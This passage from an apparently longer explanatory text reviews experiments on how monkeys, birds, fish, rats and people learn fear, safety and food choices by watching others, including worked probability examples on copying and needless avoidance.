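The observers in the flower group watched 144 one-minute scenes of a monkey apparently terrified of flowers, and afterwards they reached over real artificial flowers as quickly as before. They seem to have taken the tapes seriously, since Cook and Mineka saw monkeys retreat from the screen during the frightening scenes and occasionally try to pick up the treat in the picture. The monkeys paid less attention in the later sessions, however.

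The crocodile experiment also rules out general nervousness as the reason monkeys came to fear the crocodile. Both groups saw the same fear and both toys, but the observers in the rabbit group did not become afraid of the crocodile. They should have if watching a frightened companion made monkeys nervous and nervous monkeys were quicker to fear a reptile than a rabbit.

This is good evidence that rhesus monkeys learn some fears socially more easily than others. To count as what Ohman and Mineka call a selective association, the difference must meet two more conditions. Monkeys must be able to learn about flowers in some other context, since otherwise they may just be bad at noticing them, and snakes must not be the better signal for everything. An earlier experiment by Cook and Mineka met both conditions, because monkeys learned about equally fast whether videotaped flowers or toy snakes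 signalled a food reward. Ohman and Mineka describe no such test for the crocodile and the rabbit, so the evidence for a selective association is weaker there.

The experiments found no significant effect with flowers, but they tested only a few toys on small groups of monkeys. A live demonstrator or a different flower might have had an effect. The final test came only two to five days after the last session, so the three-month result comes from other experiments.

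The origin of the bias is less certain. The observers had never met snakes, crocodiles, flowers or rabbits, so they are unlikely to have learned it, and Cook and Mineka attribute it to natural selection. India, where rhesus monkeys evolved, has many venomous snakes, but there was little direct evidence that snakes had preyed on these monkeys, and even less that crocodiles had. The monkeys may have inherited a readiness to fear snakes that extends to anything similar. Cook and Mineka suggested tests with harmless reptiles such as turtles, and with primates that evolved where there were no dangerous snakes.

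This selectivity makes it hard for a nervous monkey to spread a needless fear of flowers through its group. But it might also make monkeys slow to learn from each other about a danger their ancestors never faced, such as an electric fence.

### Mobbing and alarm calls in birds

Some birds are less selective about what they learn to fear. Many small birds mob predators, gathering around them, calling loudly and sometimes diving at them. In 1978 the German biologist Eberhard Curio and his colleagues studied this behaviour in European blackbirds, which are not close relatives of the red-winged blackbirds mentioned earlier. They placed two birds so that one saw a stuffed owl while the other saw a harmless object in the same direction. When the first bird mobbed the owl, it seemed to the second to be mobbing the harmless object. The second bird learned to mob the object too, and another bird could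 then learn this from it.

Only the first demonstrator in such a chain has seen an owl. The later birds learn from companions that are mistaken rather than bluffing, and they could not tell this from a demonstrator's behaviour. Monkeys can also pass on a fear they learned from others. One of the two demonstrators in Cook and Mineka's tapes had grown up in the laboratory and had learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey. Every observer also saw the tape of the other demonstrator, which had grown up in the wild, so the experiments don't show how effective the laboratory-raised monkey was alone.

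Recent field experiments have found similar learning in wild birds, from sound alone. In *Auditory risk recognition is socially transmitted across territory borders in wild birds*, Szymkowiak (2024) studied wood warblers, small songbirds that nest on the forest floor. A pair of warblers can usually hear the alarm calls of several neighbours. Szymkowiak tested whether the birds could learn from these calls that an unfamiliar sound meant danger. He used sounds that no warbler could have heard before, the opening riffs of two punk rock songs, Iggy Pop's *The Passenger* and *Outsider* by the Polish band Pidżama Porno.

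The experiment began with 12 pairs in a Polish national park, at a time when their young were one or two days old:

1. Szymkowiak played both riffs near each nest. The parents reacted no more strongly than they did to the song of a chaffinch, a common and harmless bird.
2. Over one day, he played one of the riffs five times from about 50 metres away. Two seconds after the start of each playback, a second loudspeaker added warbler alarm calls, as if a neighbour had reacted to the sound. The pair also heard the other riff five times without alarm calls.
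3. The next day he played both riffs near the nest again, without alarm calls, and measured how often the parents called and how long they took to resume feeding their young.
4. He repeated this test seven to nine days later, when the young were almost ready to leave the nest.

In the first test, seven of the 11 remaining pairs responded more strongly to the riff that they had heard with alarm calls. They gave alarm calls of their own and stopped feeding their young for a time. Repetition alone can't explain this, because they had heard the other riff just as often. Seven pairs were still available for the second test. Four of them had learned to respond more strongly to one riff, and all four did so again. The other three had ignored both riffs in the first test and ignored them again.

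The sample was small, and the experiment used loudspeakers in place of live neighbours. Szymkowiak could not tell whether the warblers took the riff for a predator's voice or for the alarm call of an unknown species. But the birds were wild and faced a real threat from predators, which destroyed five of the 12 nests during the experiment.

Szymkowiak also cites results from other birds. Superb fairy-wrens learned to recognise other species' alarm calls by hearing them together with calls they already knew. Great tits learned unfamiliar sounds from the mobbing calls of their own species.

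Because the riffs were harmless, the experiment also shows how long birds can keep responding to a false alarm. Four pairs still responded a week or more later, although they had heard the riff in the first test and nothing bad had followed. Each time, their young had to wait for food. That is a small loss if the sound really does signal a predator, and a warbler has no safe way to find out whether it does.

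### Why calm companions are less convincing

Monkeys can also learn from a companion that is not afraid. In 1986, Mineka and Cook reported that first watching a calm monkey with snakes largely protected laboratory-reared monkeys from acquiring a fear of snakes when they later watched a frightened monkey. They called this immunization, by analogy with a vaccine.

This protection against learning fear could be dangerous, because a group of inexperienced monkeys could make each other less likely to heed an accurate warning. Most laboratory-reared monkeys are calm around snakes because they have never learned to fear them, and an observer may be unable to tell this ignorance from knowledge that a snake is harmless.

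Barks and Godin (2013), in *Can Convict Cichlids (Amatitlania siquia) Socially Learn the Degree of Predation Risk*, tested whether young fish could learn both danger and safety from others. Convict cichlids are small Central American fish that are wary of unfamiliar objects. Barks and Godin trained groups of four demonstrators with either a fat or a thin metal cylinder. They frightened some groups by repeatedly sweeping a net through the tank while the cylinder was in view. Other groups lived with the cylinder for about 20 hours until they were used to it.

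Groups of four observers then watched from a neighbouring tank for three minutes as the demonstrators met the cylinder again. A control group saw the cylinder with no demonstrators. The next day Barks and Godin lowered the thin cylinder into each observer tank and recorded how much the fish hid and fed. Some observers had seen the fat cylinder instead, to test whether watching frightened fish merely made them nervous in general. If it did, they would also hide more when they met the thin cylinder.

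In 90 trials, Barks and Godin found no sign that the observers had learned about the cylinder. The frightened demonstrators hid and stopped feeding, as intended, and the observers tended to hide more when their demonstrators did. But a day later, observers of frightened fish, calm fish and no fish did not differ significantly. Observers whose demonstrators had hidden most hid somewhat more than others, but they did so equally with both cylinders, so this looks like general nervousness.

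The fish did not learn that the cylinder was dangerous either, so the experiment cannot show that danger is easier to learn than safety. The demonstrators were strangers to the observers, which may have mattered, and the calm ones were still slightly wary of the cylinder. Evidence for a difference comes from other research. Barks and Godin point out that many animals learn about threats from others, and that animals can learn to fear even plastic discs and flashing lights. They knew of no case in which an animal had learned that something was harmless from how its companions behaved towards it. The immunized monkeys come close, but they did not already have a strong fear of snakes, so their calm demonstrators prevented a fear rather than removing one.

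Barks and Godin's explanation is that calm behaviour is weak evidence of safety. An animal reacts to a predator only if it notices the predator, recognises it as dangerous and is motivated to respond. Suppose one unfamiliar object in ten is dangerous, and a companion shows alarm at 60% of dangerous objects and 5% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the companion's alarm raises the chance that an object is dangerous from 10% to about 57%, while its calm lowers the chance only to about 4.5%. More calm companions would lower it further, but not by much if they all lack the same experience.

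A rat with food on its breath has already exposed itself to any poison in the food, so it is better evidence of safety than a fish feeding calmly near a predator, which may have been lucky so far. This may partly explain why rats can recover from a food aversion after meeting a companion that has eaten the food, while there is so little evidence of animals losing a fear of predators in a similar way.

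Missing a predator also harms an animal far more than a false alarm does. Ohman and Mineka argue that the brain's system for detecting threats is therefore quick and imprecise, and more prone to false alarms than to missed dangers. An observer with such a system should need much less evidence to learn a fear than to give one up.

Animals also have less need to learn from others what is safe, because they can often learn this alone at little risk. A wary animal that keeps its distance from a harmless thing can gradually stop reacting to it, a process called habituation. Barks and Godin cite harbour seals, which at first respond to the underwater calls of all killer whales but later ignore the calls of local populations that eat only fish.

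Habituation can be slow when the fear is strong. In a second experiment in 1980, Mineka and her colleagues gave eight wild-reared monkeys seven sessions of prolonged exposure to a snake. The monkeys became quicker to reach for food near it. They calmed down within each session, but were no less disturbed from one session to the next. In a final test, only three of the eight showed a substantial and lasting change.

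## How people learn danger by watching someone else get hurt

People also learn fear from one another's reactions, as monkeys learn to fear snakes, and they can tell researchers afterwards what they noticed and believed. They can also play games in which some choices lead to harm, so psychologists can study whom people copy as well as what they come to fear. The harm is usually a brief electric shock, which experimenters adjust until it is uncomfortable but not painful, so a person who makes a mistake can try again, unlike an animal that eats a deadly food.

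### The standard experiment

Most of these studies use much the same procedure. The version in *Endogenous opioids regulate social threat learning in humans* has five steps:

1. The experimenters attach electrodes to the observer and warn that a shock may come at any time.
2. The observer watches videos of a demonstrator sitting at a screen. A blue square and a yellow square each appear on the screen 24 times, for nine seconds at a time.
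3. On half the occasions when one of the colours appears, the demonstrator receives a shock 6.5 seconds later, twitches an arm and blinks. The other colour never brings a shock, and the demonstrator watches it calmly.
4. The observer then sees the same squares directly, 12 times each, without any shocks.
5. The experimenters compare the observer's reactions to the two colours.

Researchers usually measure skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes the sweat glands more active. If it rises more for the colour that came before the demonstrator's shocks, the observer must have learned this by watching, because the observer never received a shock with either square. Surprise and attention also raise skin conductance, so some researchers also measure the observer's blink at a sudden noise, which is stronger when the person is afraid.

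In 2004 the psychologists Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps compared three ways of learning to associate a picture of an angry face with a shock. One group received shocks, another watched a demonstrator receive them, and the experimenters told a third to expect shocks with a particular face. When people could see the face, all three groups showed similar levels of fear, measured by skin conductance. When the experimenters flashed the face and covered it too quickly for people to consciously see it, those who had received or watched the shocks still reacted, but those who had only been told about them did not.

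Olsson, Nearing and Phelps (2007), in *Learning fears by observing others*, looked for similarities in the brain between learning fear by watching and learning it from direct experience. They scanned people who were watching someone else receive shocks and who knew they would be treated the same way. The amygdala, which is essential for learning fear from direct experience, became active while they watched and again when they took that person's place. Dobbs and Ochsner point out in *Learning fear by watching* that activity in the amygdala and two other regions also predicted how well people learned. This is better evidence of a role in learning than activity alone, because the amygdala might respond to any unpleasant scene.

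### Learning from friends and mothers

The demonstrator in the standard video is a stranger who reacts clearly and on cue. In *Observational learning of fear in real time procedure*, Szczepanik, Kaźmierowska and colleagues (2020) made the situation more natural by recruiting 35 pairs of male friends. One friend in each pair received the shocks while the other watched over a live video link. The demonstrators knew which colour would bring shocks, and the experimenters asked them not to hide their discomfort.

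The observers reacted strongly when they saw their friends receive shocks, but only 14 of the 35 could say afterwards which colour had predicted the shocks. Only those 14 had stronger skin conductance responses to that colour than to the other when they saw the squares themselves. In most earlier studies with videos, nearly everyone had noticed the link between colour and shock, and the researchers had left out the few who had not.

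Real reactions may be harder to read than acted ones, even in a friend. Szczepanik and colleagues also suspect that the noises they used to measure blinking distracted the observers, and that the link between colour and shock was hard to notice because the shock followed the colour only half the time. Whatever the reason, distress at another person's pain was not enough to teach most observers what to avoid. This resembles the experiment in which monkeys saw a frightened companion but not the snake.

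Very young children can learn fear from a facial expression alone. Gerull and Rapee (2002), in *Mother knows best*, showed 30 toddlers a rubber snake and a rubber spider. Each child's mother reacted to one toy with a negative expression and to the other with a positive one. The children saw the toys again after one and ten minutes, while their mothers kept a neutral expression. They showed more fear and avoidance of the toy their mother had reacted to negatively. Girls avoided it more than boys did.

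Nothing bad had happened to the mothers, so the toddlers could not tell whether the toys were dangerous. Fears learned this way could contribute to anxiety disorders. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* cites research in which people with panic disorder recalled seeing others react fearfully to bodily sensations more often in their youth than healthy people did. But their disorder may also make them remember such occasions better.

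Adults seem harder to mislead when they can see what happens to the demonstrator. Selbing and Olsson (2019), in *Anxious behaviour in a demonstrator affects observational learning*, expected an anxious demonstrator to make people worse at telling a dangerous image from a safe one. They used an unpleasant sound instead of a shock. One group of observers watched a demonstrator who looked afraid before the sound and calm when the safe image appeared, while the other group's demonstrator looked afraid of both images.

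*Learning From the Behaviors and Experiences of Others* (Selbing, 2017), an earlier account of this experiment with 83 participants, reports that both groups learned the difference equally well. The observers probably noticed that only one image ever led to the sound, whatever the demonstrator's face suggested. However, in the final test, the expectation of the sound faded more slowly in the group that had watched the anxious demonstrator. The blackbirds that learned to mob a harmless object had only another bird's alarm to learn from, without seeing any such outcomes.

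### Skilled and unskilled demonstrators

An observer can copy what a demonstrator does or learn from what happens to the demonstrator. Selbing, Lindström and Olsson separated the two in a 2014 experiment that Selbing describes. They asked 42 people to choose repeatedly between two abstract pictures. One picture led to a shock 20% of the time and the other 80%, and participants had to learn which was which.

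Before each choice, participants could watch a demonstrator choose between the same pictures. The demonstrator seemed to be another participant but was working with the researchers, and a computer controlled the choices. For half the participants, the demonstrator learned quickly and chose well. For the others, the demonstrator chose at random. The researchers did not tell anyone how skilled the demonstrator was. They also varied how much the participants could see:

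| What participants saw | With a skilled demonstrator | With a random demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Learned alone | Learned alone |
| The demonstrator's choices | Copied them increasingly and did better | Did not copy them and gained nothing |
| The choices and any shocks | Learned from the outcomes and did better | Learned from the outcomes and did equally well |

People worked out from experience whether a demonstrator was worth copying. When they could see the demonstrator's shocks as well as the choices, the demonstrator's skill made no difference, and a calculation shows why. Suppose an observer knows the two shock rates but not which picture has which. If the demonstrator chooses the picture on the left and gets a shock, the chance that it is the bad one rises from 50% to 80%. If there is no shock, the chance that it is the good one rises to 80%. The figures are the same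 for the picture on the right, so each outcome is equally informative whichever picture the demonstrator chose.

But people may overlook what happens to a demonstrator if they expect the demonstrator to do badly. In a follow-up experiment, Selbing and Olsson told some of 46 participants that their demonstrators had performed well and told the rest the opposite. All participants could see the demonstrators' choices and shocks. Those who expected poor demonstrators did worse, whether or not the demonstrators really were poor. Their pupils widened less just before the demonstrator chose, a sign of lower attention, and they made more mistakes when estimating how many shocks the demonstrator had received.

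People's preference for skilled demonstrators may make more sense when there are many options. Selbing tested this with simulated observers that learned only from a demonstrator's choices and outcomes. With three or ten options, the observers did better with a knowledgeable demonstrator if they began with low or average expectations of the options, but not if they began with high ones. This is probably because an expert rarely tries the bad options, so an optimistic observer has little chance to find out that they are bad.

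An expert's choices alone reveal even less about danger. Selbing illustrates this with the softmax rule, a common model of how a learner chooses among options:

chance of choosing option i = exp(Qᵢ / β) ÷ the sum of exp(Qₖ / β) over all options k

Q is the estimated value of an option, as in the learning rule in the first section, and β sets how often the learner chooses something other than the best option. Suppose five options are worth 50, 25, 0, −25 and −50, the demonstrator knows these values, and β is 10. In 100 choices, the demonstrator would choose the best option about 92 times and the second best seven or eight times, and would probably never choose either of the two worst.

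An observer who copies this demonstrator will do well but cannot tell which of the untouched options is the most dangerous. This does not matter while the two good options are available. If both disappear, the observer has to choose among three options that look almost equally unpopular, although one is harmless and another is the worst.

### How avoidance passes along a chain of people

Copying can also preserve avoidance that serves no purpose. Lindström and Olsson (2015), in *Mechanisms of social avoidance learning*, studied how the threat of punishment can maintain behaviour even when punishment is rare or absent. In one experiment, participants watched a video of someone who always chose picture A, then made their own choice under threat of a shock for a wrong answer. They made the same choice more than 95% of the time, according to the news site ZME Science. The figure was 60% when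 they were offered a reward for the right answer instead, and below 70% when the punishment was arbitrary and copying apparently gave no protection.

The researchers also found that a habit of choosing A could pass from one group of people to the next. The habit remained strong after five such generations, although the choice had no real significance for the individual or the group, according to a press release from the researchers' university, Karolinska Institutet (2015).

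The difference between copying 95% and 60% of the time has a large effect over several generations. Suppose each person makes one choice between A and B after watching the previous person, and copies B as faithfully as A. After five people have copied in turn, the last will choose A with probability

0.5 + 0.5 × (2f − 1)⁵

where f is the chance that each person copies correctly. With f at 0.95, this is about 80%. With f at 0.6 it is almost exactly 50%, so the original choice has left no trace. In this example, the threat of a shock makes the difference between a lasting tradition and one that disappears.

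A needless tradition of this kind is hard to correct for the same reason as a mistaken warning, because people who avoid an option get no evidence about it. Suppose options A and B are both worth 0, and someone values A correctly but has learned from others to value B at −10. If they follow the softmax rule with β at 2, they will try B only about once in 150 choices. A harmless experience with B will then raise their estimate to −7 (by the learning rule in the first section, with a learning rate of 0.3), but they will still try it only about once in 34 choices.

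The opposite mistake, needless boldness, ends much sooner when errors are survivable. If B is really worth −10 but the person thinks it is worth 0, they will choose it half the time and soon find out. People in a group can also prolong each other's needless caution, because when nobody tries B, nobody can watch someone else survive it.

Each safe choice of A may even seem to confirm the tradition of avoiding B. A person who expects an occasional shock from A and does not receive one will value A more highly, because the result was better than expected. But this would happen whether B was deadly or harmless, so a follower may be unable to tell a tradition that saves lives from one that only removes a good option.

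People may also keep avoiding something even when avoiding it puts them at a disadvantage. In *Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans* (Mueller, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), 89 people learned about a threat online by watching someone else. A day later, after a reminder, the threat still influenced which way they went in a computer task where avoiding it had a disadvantage.

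Lindström suggests that arbitrary food prohibitions could last in a similar way, because people would fear their group's disapproval if they ate the forbidden food. This differs slightly from a mistaken belief about poison, since other people may really harm someone who breaks the rule. Testing the food in private would correct a mistake about poison but would not remove the threat of disapproval. Some inherited food taboos do protect people from real toxins, as a later section describes.

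### Learning safety from a calm demonstrator

Watching someone else face a feared thing unharmed could correct a needless fear without requiring the observer to take the risk. Golkar, Selbing and three colleagues tested this in a 2013 experiment with 49 men. Each man saw two angry faces nine times each and learned to fear the one that came with a shock on six of its nine appearances.

The participants then watched one of two videos, in which both faces appeared six times on a screen without any shocks. One video showed only the screen, while the other also showed a calm demonstrator sitting in front of it. The experimenters then gave each participant three shocks while the screen was black, because unexpected shocks often bring back a fear that has faded. Finally, they showed him the faces again.

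The men who had seen only the screen became afraid of the face again. Those who had watched the calm demonstrator no longer reacted more strongly to it than to the safe face. Another 19 men watched a demonstrator receive four shocks with the feared face and react to them, and these men remained more afraid of it. The effect therefore depended on what happened to the demonstrator, not just on a companion's presence.

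In a brain imaging study, *Neural signals of vicarious extinction learning*, Golkar, Haaker and colleagues (2016) taught each participant to fear two images. Participants then watched a demonstrator receive shocks with one image but not the other. Selbing reports that fear returned much less for the image the demonstrator had seen without being shocked.

A calm fish may not know about a predator, but calm was much better evidence of safety in the 2013 experiment because the demonstrator appeared to face the same threat of shocks. If the shocks had continued at the original rate of two in three, a demonstrator would have had a 1 in 729 chance of escaping all six. Selbing raises the possibility that the men who saw only the screen learned less because nobody in their video was at risk. If so, the experiment exaggerated the advantage of watching someone else over facing the image oneself.

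Psychologists think that watching someone stay calm around a feared thing adds a memory of safety without erasing the original fear. The new memory depends more than the fear does on the setting where it formed, so the fear can return somewhere else. Therapists already use calm demonstrations to treat phobias, sometimes handling the feared thing before the patient does. The experiments suggest that this could help, but all their participants were healthy and had learned the fear only minutes before.

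Watching a calm demonstrator first can also protect people from learning a fear later, much as it protected Mineka and Cook's monkeys. Golkar and Olsson found that it protected people better than seeing the image without a demonstrator. In another study, Golkar and two colleagues found that people learned both fear and safety more readily from members of their own group. That helps if the group knows the local dangers, but people may also be too quick to believe a calm friend who doesn't know them.

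### Association, belief or a special social ability

Psychologists disagree about how an observer learns from seeing someone else get hurt. Many think the process is largely ordinary conditioning, as Mineka and Cook proposed for monkeys, with the sight of another person's pain as the unpleasant event. Cecilia Heyes argues that social learning uses ordinary associative mechanisms, and that any special adaptation lies in what animals attend to or find motivating. *Social learning through associative processes* (Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2019) applies a mathematical theory of associative learning to several kinds of social learning, including learning to avoid danger. The paper gives a supporting role to inborn predispositions towards signals from other individuals.

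The amygdala's activity fits this account, as does people's response to faces they did not consciously see. But participants in Olsson and Phelps's experiment saw the faces clearly while learning, so their later reactions show only that a learned fear can operate without awareness, which leaves open whether people can acquire one that way. Other studies also raise difficulties for the account. Selbing cites one that failed to find some typical features of conditioning in observational learning. In another, children learned fear from pictures of frightened faces, although the pictures did not seem to frighten them.

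Other psychologists think the fear comes from beliefs that observers form, such as "the blue square sometimes comes before a shock". This would explain why only the friends who could name the right colour reacted more strongly to it. However, Szczepanik and colleagues asked about the colours after the test, so some people may have worked out the answer by noticing their own reactions. The group that knew the right colour had only 14 people, and the experiment did not control who noticed the connection.

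In *Learning via instructions about observations*, Kasran, Hughes and De Houwer (2022) tested the belief account more directly. If observational learning depends only on beliefs, reading an accurate description of a scene should have the same effect as watching it. In their first experiment, some participants watched a man taste two cookies and react with pleasure to one and disgust to the other. Others only read which reaction he would show to each. Two later experiments, with 60 and 190 people, made the same comparison with a person who showed distress when certain images appeared.

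Reading changed what people liked and feared in all the experiments, but the results were mixed on whether it was as powerful as watching. People can therefore acquire a fear from a description of someone else's distress, which is hard to explain by repeated association alone, though watching may still add something. Olsson and Phelps proposed that two processes operate together, one in the amygdala that does not need awareness and one in the cortex that does. A two-process theory like this fits nearly all these findings, but that also makes it harder to disprove.

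Some evidence suggests that understanding other minds also plays a part. The medial prefrontal cortex, which is active when people think about what others feel or believe, was one of the regions that predicted learning in the 2007 imaging study. In *Vicarious Fear Learning Depends on Empathic Appraisals and Trait Empathy*, Olsson and colleagues (2016) asked some observers to increase their empathy with the demonstrator and others to reduce it. Those who increased it learned the most. In *Physiological synchrony predicts observational threat learning in humans*, Pärnamets, Espinosa and Olsson (2020) studied live pairs who took turns as demonstrator and observer. The more closely a person's bodily reactions matched their partner's, the more that person learned.

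People could learn danger by watching others without a separate social learning system. Empathy could make the demonstrator's pain more unpleasant for the observer, or direct attention to what caused it, and the observer could then learn the danger through ordinary association or reasoning. Empathy's effect is also inconsistent, since the empathy scores of Szczepanik's observers were only weakly, and not significantly, related to their reactions. Brain scans cannot easily show whether a separate system is involved, because the amygdala and insula are also active when people learn about a threat from words alone, according to the review *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing*.

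## When fish, rats and people copy instead of trying for themselves

The monkeys and people in the fear experiments learned by watching because the researchers gave them no other way. Outside the laboratory, an animal can usually watch others or try an option itself, and copying is not always better. A group whose members only copied each other could go on doing something that no longer worked. Biologists therefore expect natural selection to favour social learning strategies, which are rules for when and whom to copy.

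Kevin Laland, a biologist at the University of St Andrews, proposed a list of such rules in 2004. He divided them into "who" and "when" strategies, a distinction that *Adaptive Trade-offs in the Use of Social and Personal Information* also uses. The "who" strategies include copying successful individuals, older ones, relatives or the majority. Two of the "when" strategies bear most directly on lethal options:

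- **Copy when uncertain.** An animal relies on others when it does not know which option is better.
- **Copy when asocial learning is costly.** An animal relies on others when trying an option itself would be dangerous or laborious, as the costly information hypothesis predicts. ("Asocial learning" is another term for individual learning.)

An animal that encounters an unfamiliar and dangerous food has two reasons to copy others, because it knows little about the food and could be harmed by trying it. Seeing the animal copy therefore does not show whether it follows a rule based on ignorance or one based on danger. To find out, researchers have to vary the animal's knowledge and the danger separately.

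| | Trying is safe and easy | Trying is dangerous or laborious |
|---|---|---|
| The animal knows which option is better | Neither rule favours copying | Only the cost rule favours copying |
| The animal does not know | Only the uncertainty rule favours copying | Both rules favour copying |

The two rules also protect against different dangers. An animal can follow the cost rule only if it notices the danger before it chooses, as it may with a predator but not with a tasteless poison. The uncertainty rule applies to any unfamiliar food, but it does not help an animal that is wrongly confident a food is safe, such as one that has eaten a deadly food twice and survived.

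### Sticklebacks with unreliable or outdated knowledge

In *Nine-spined sticklebacks exploit the most reliable source*, van Bergen, Coolen and Laland (2004) tested how fish weigh their own knowledge against what they see others do. They trained 96 sticklebacks and then contradicted what the fish had learned. The tank had a feeder at each end. In each ten-minute session, the rich feeder delivered three bloodworms six times and the poor feeder did so twice. The same feeder was the rich one in all 18 sessions for some fish, in 14 (78%) for others and in ten (56%) for a third group.

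Each fish then watched three demonstrators feeding at each end of the tank for ten minutes. This time, the richer feeder was the one that had usually been poor. The observer could see how much the demonstrators fed, but not the food itself. The researchers then removed the demonstrators, so the observer could not choose a feeder just to join other fish, and recorded which feeder it visited first.

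In a second experiment, all the fish received completely reliable training. The 87 that learned from it saw the contradictory demonstration one, three, five or seven days later.

| The fish's own knowledge | Fish that trusted it over the demonstration |
|---|---|
| 100% reliable | 19 of 23 |
| 78% reliable | 10 of 20 |
| 56% reliable | 7 of 20 |
| 100% reliable, 1 day old | 19 of 23 |
| 100% reliable, 3 days old | 13 of 22 |
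| 100% reliable, 5 days old | 10 of 20 |
| 100% reliable, 7 days old | 4 of 22 |

The fish with the least reliable training had probably learned nothing from it. They showed no significant preference before the demonstration, and afterwards they chose much as untrained fish had in an earlier study. The 78% group provides better evidence that fish copy when they are uncertain. These fish followed the demonstration significantly less often than untrained fish, so their training still influenced them, but as a group they no longer preferred the feeder they remembered.

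A rough calculation shows why this group might have been divided. Suppose a fish estimates how likely its remembered feeder is to be rich from its 18 sessions, plus one imaginary session for each feeder to allow for the small sample. Its estimates are 95%, 75% and 55% for the three levels of training. If it thinks the demonstration is 80% likely to be right (an invented figure), Bayes' rule lowers these estimates to about 83%, 43% and 23%. The middle estimate is close to 50%, so small differences in how much each fish trusted the demonstrators could have split the group.

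The fish in the second experiment might have copied more as time passed because they had forgotten their training. Van Bergen and colleagues think this unlikely for delays of up to five days, since those fish were still less likely than untrained ones to follow the demonstration. After seven days the difference had disappeared, so forgetting remains possible, though the closely related three-spined stickleback can remember a feeding place for up to eight days. Forgetting might also be useful where food supplies change often, and it would make an animal copy more without having to judge its own uncertainty.

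The sticklebacks could have settled the conflict by checking both feeders, but those with unreliable or old knowledge did this no more than the others, at least in the first 90 seconds. Van Bergen and colleagues suggest that the fish were reluctant to cross open water, where predators would threaten them in the wild. In *Species difference in adaptive use of public information in sticklebacks*, Coolen, van Bergen and colleagues found that nine-spined sticklebacks preferred to hide in vegetation during a demonstration, while three-spined ones did not. Both species could find food by watching where others fed, but only the nine-spined ones could judge which place was better from others' success.

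### Uncertain and dissatisfied rats

Rats also seem to rely more on their companions when they are uncertain. Galef, Dudley and Whiskin (2008) tested this in *Social learning of food preferences in 'dissatisfied' and 'uncertain' Norway rats*, using three experiments in which rats chose between unfamiliar foods. Uncertain and dissatisfied rats both relied more on social learning, as formal models had predicted.

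Dissatisfaction differs from uncertainty because an animal may know exactly how poor its situation is. In one rule studied by the economist Karl Schlag, an individual keeps its present behaviour with a probability equal to how well that behaviour works, on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise copies someone at random. An animal whose diet scores 0.9 would copy one time in ten, and one whose diet scores 0.2 would copy four times in five. The rule is easy to follow because the animal doesn't have to compare its results with anyone else's.

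Rats copy sick companions too, so copying more is not always safer for them. A poor diet that leads rats to copy more could therefore make a colony easier to poison with slow-acting bait.

### Minnows that copy in danger

Mike Webster and Kevin Laland tested the cost rule with European minnows in *Social Learning Strategies and Predation Risk* (2008). The minnows could feed in either of two places, and demonstrators had indicated one of them. Webster and Laland simulated three levels of danger from predators, which they called low, indirect and high. In the first experiment the minnows had no experience of either place, while in the second they had learned something that conflicted with the demonstration.

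In both experiments, the minnows favoured the demonstrated place more when the danger was high. In the first, they also moved between the two places less often. The second experiment tests the cost rule better, because the fish already had information of their own and the researchers varied only the danger. A minnow that copied only when uncertain should have relied on its own information equally at every level of danger, unless the threat made it doubt what it knew.

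The danger came from searching for food, and copying could reduce the time a minnow spent exposed to a predator. The experiment doesn't show whether a minnow would also copy to avoid an option that was itself lethal. That would be harder, since the minnow might have no warning before it chose.

Van Bergen and colleagues describe a similar result with guppies, small tropical fish that live in shoals. Guppies that knew where to find food ignored others feeding elsewhere, but followed them if using their own knowledge meant losing sight of the shoal. This fits the cost rule, because a lone fish is easier prey. However, a guppy may go to the same feeder just to stay with the shoal, whether or not it has learned anything about the food there.

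Danger can make fish worse at learning from others. In *Uncertainty in risky environments*, Crane and Ferrari (2016) repeatedly exposed fathead minnows to chemical signs of danger that gave them incomplete information about the risk, to test whether uncertainty would make the minnows more influenced by other fish. As the paper's subtitle reports, a high-risk state instead interfered with social learning about both danger and safety. Fish that already treat everything as dangerous may learn little from a companion's fear and may be hard to reassure.

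### Guppies bred from survivors

Living with predators for generations may also make a species more inclined to copy. Guppies in Trinidad are useful for testing this because waterfalls keep most of their predators out of the upper parts of streams. In a 2019 comparison from one river, fish from the dangerous part seemed to prefer feeding places that others had demonstrated, while fish from the safer part avoided them. But the two parts of a stream also differ in light, food and how crowded the guppies are, so predators may not be the cause of the difference in copying.

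In *Predation selection impacts social information use in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, Vila-Pouca, De Waele and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of predators from these other differences. They kept laboratory guppies with a predatory fish until about 19% were left, bred from the survivors, and repeated this for three generations. In control lines, the guppies could see and smell the predator but it could not reach them. The researchers then tested 50 females from the next generation, none of which had encountered a predator.

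Each guppy had to learn whether a blue or a black disc would move to uncover food. The other disc was stuck in place but also had food underneath, so the guppy couldn't choose by smell. Before each attempt the guppy watched a video of a demonstrator taking food from under one of the discs. For about half the guppies, the demonstrator always chose the right colour, and for the others it always chose the wrong one. A guppy passed by choosing correctly seven times in a row within 50 attempts.

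Vila-Pouca and colleagues found that descendants of survivors relied less on the demonstrator than control fish did, the opposite of what they had expected. Among control fish that passed, those with a wrong demonstrator took about 1.8 times as many attempts as those with a right one. Among descendants of survivors that passed, whether the demonstrator was right or wrong made no significant difference to the number of attempts.

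This comparison leaves out the fish that never passed. All 11 control fish with a wrong demonstrator passed, but four of the 13 with a right demonstrator did not. If the nine that passed took 15 attempts on average, counting the other four at 50 attempts each would raise the group's average to about 26, the same as for control fish with a wrong demonstrator. The demonstrators may therefore have mattered less to the control fish than the main result suggests.

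The groups also did not differ significantly on the first attempt, before the guppies had any experience of their own. Both kinds of fish showed a slight tendency to do worse after seeing a wrong demonstrator. Vila-Pouca and colleagues suggest that the descendants of survivors might have copied at first and then recognised the mistake sooner, but they had too few fish to confirm this.

The result is consistent with the minnow experiments. If animals copy when trying for themselves is risky, the guppies had little reason to copy, because they were safe during the test. Selection by predators might, for instance, favour fish that decide quickly without making them less likely to follow others when a predator is near. *Repeated parallel differentiation of social learning differences*, a study of sticklebacks, also proposes that using information about where others have been may conflict with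 staying in a group, so a species that depends on its group for safety might use that information less.

Evidence on wild guppies in immediate danger is also mixed. Vila-Pouca and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which chemical signs of danger made guppies rely more on social information, but its title reports "opposing effects" in two populations. In a 2021 experiment, guppies from dangerous waters received conflicting evidence about whether they were safe. They prioritized social information only when their own evidence was uncertain because it came from an unfamiliar signal. Copying may therefore depend on uncertainty as well as danger, even for fish used to predators.

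### Why people copy too little in experiments

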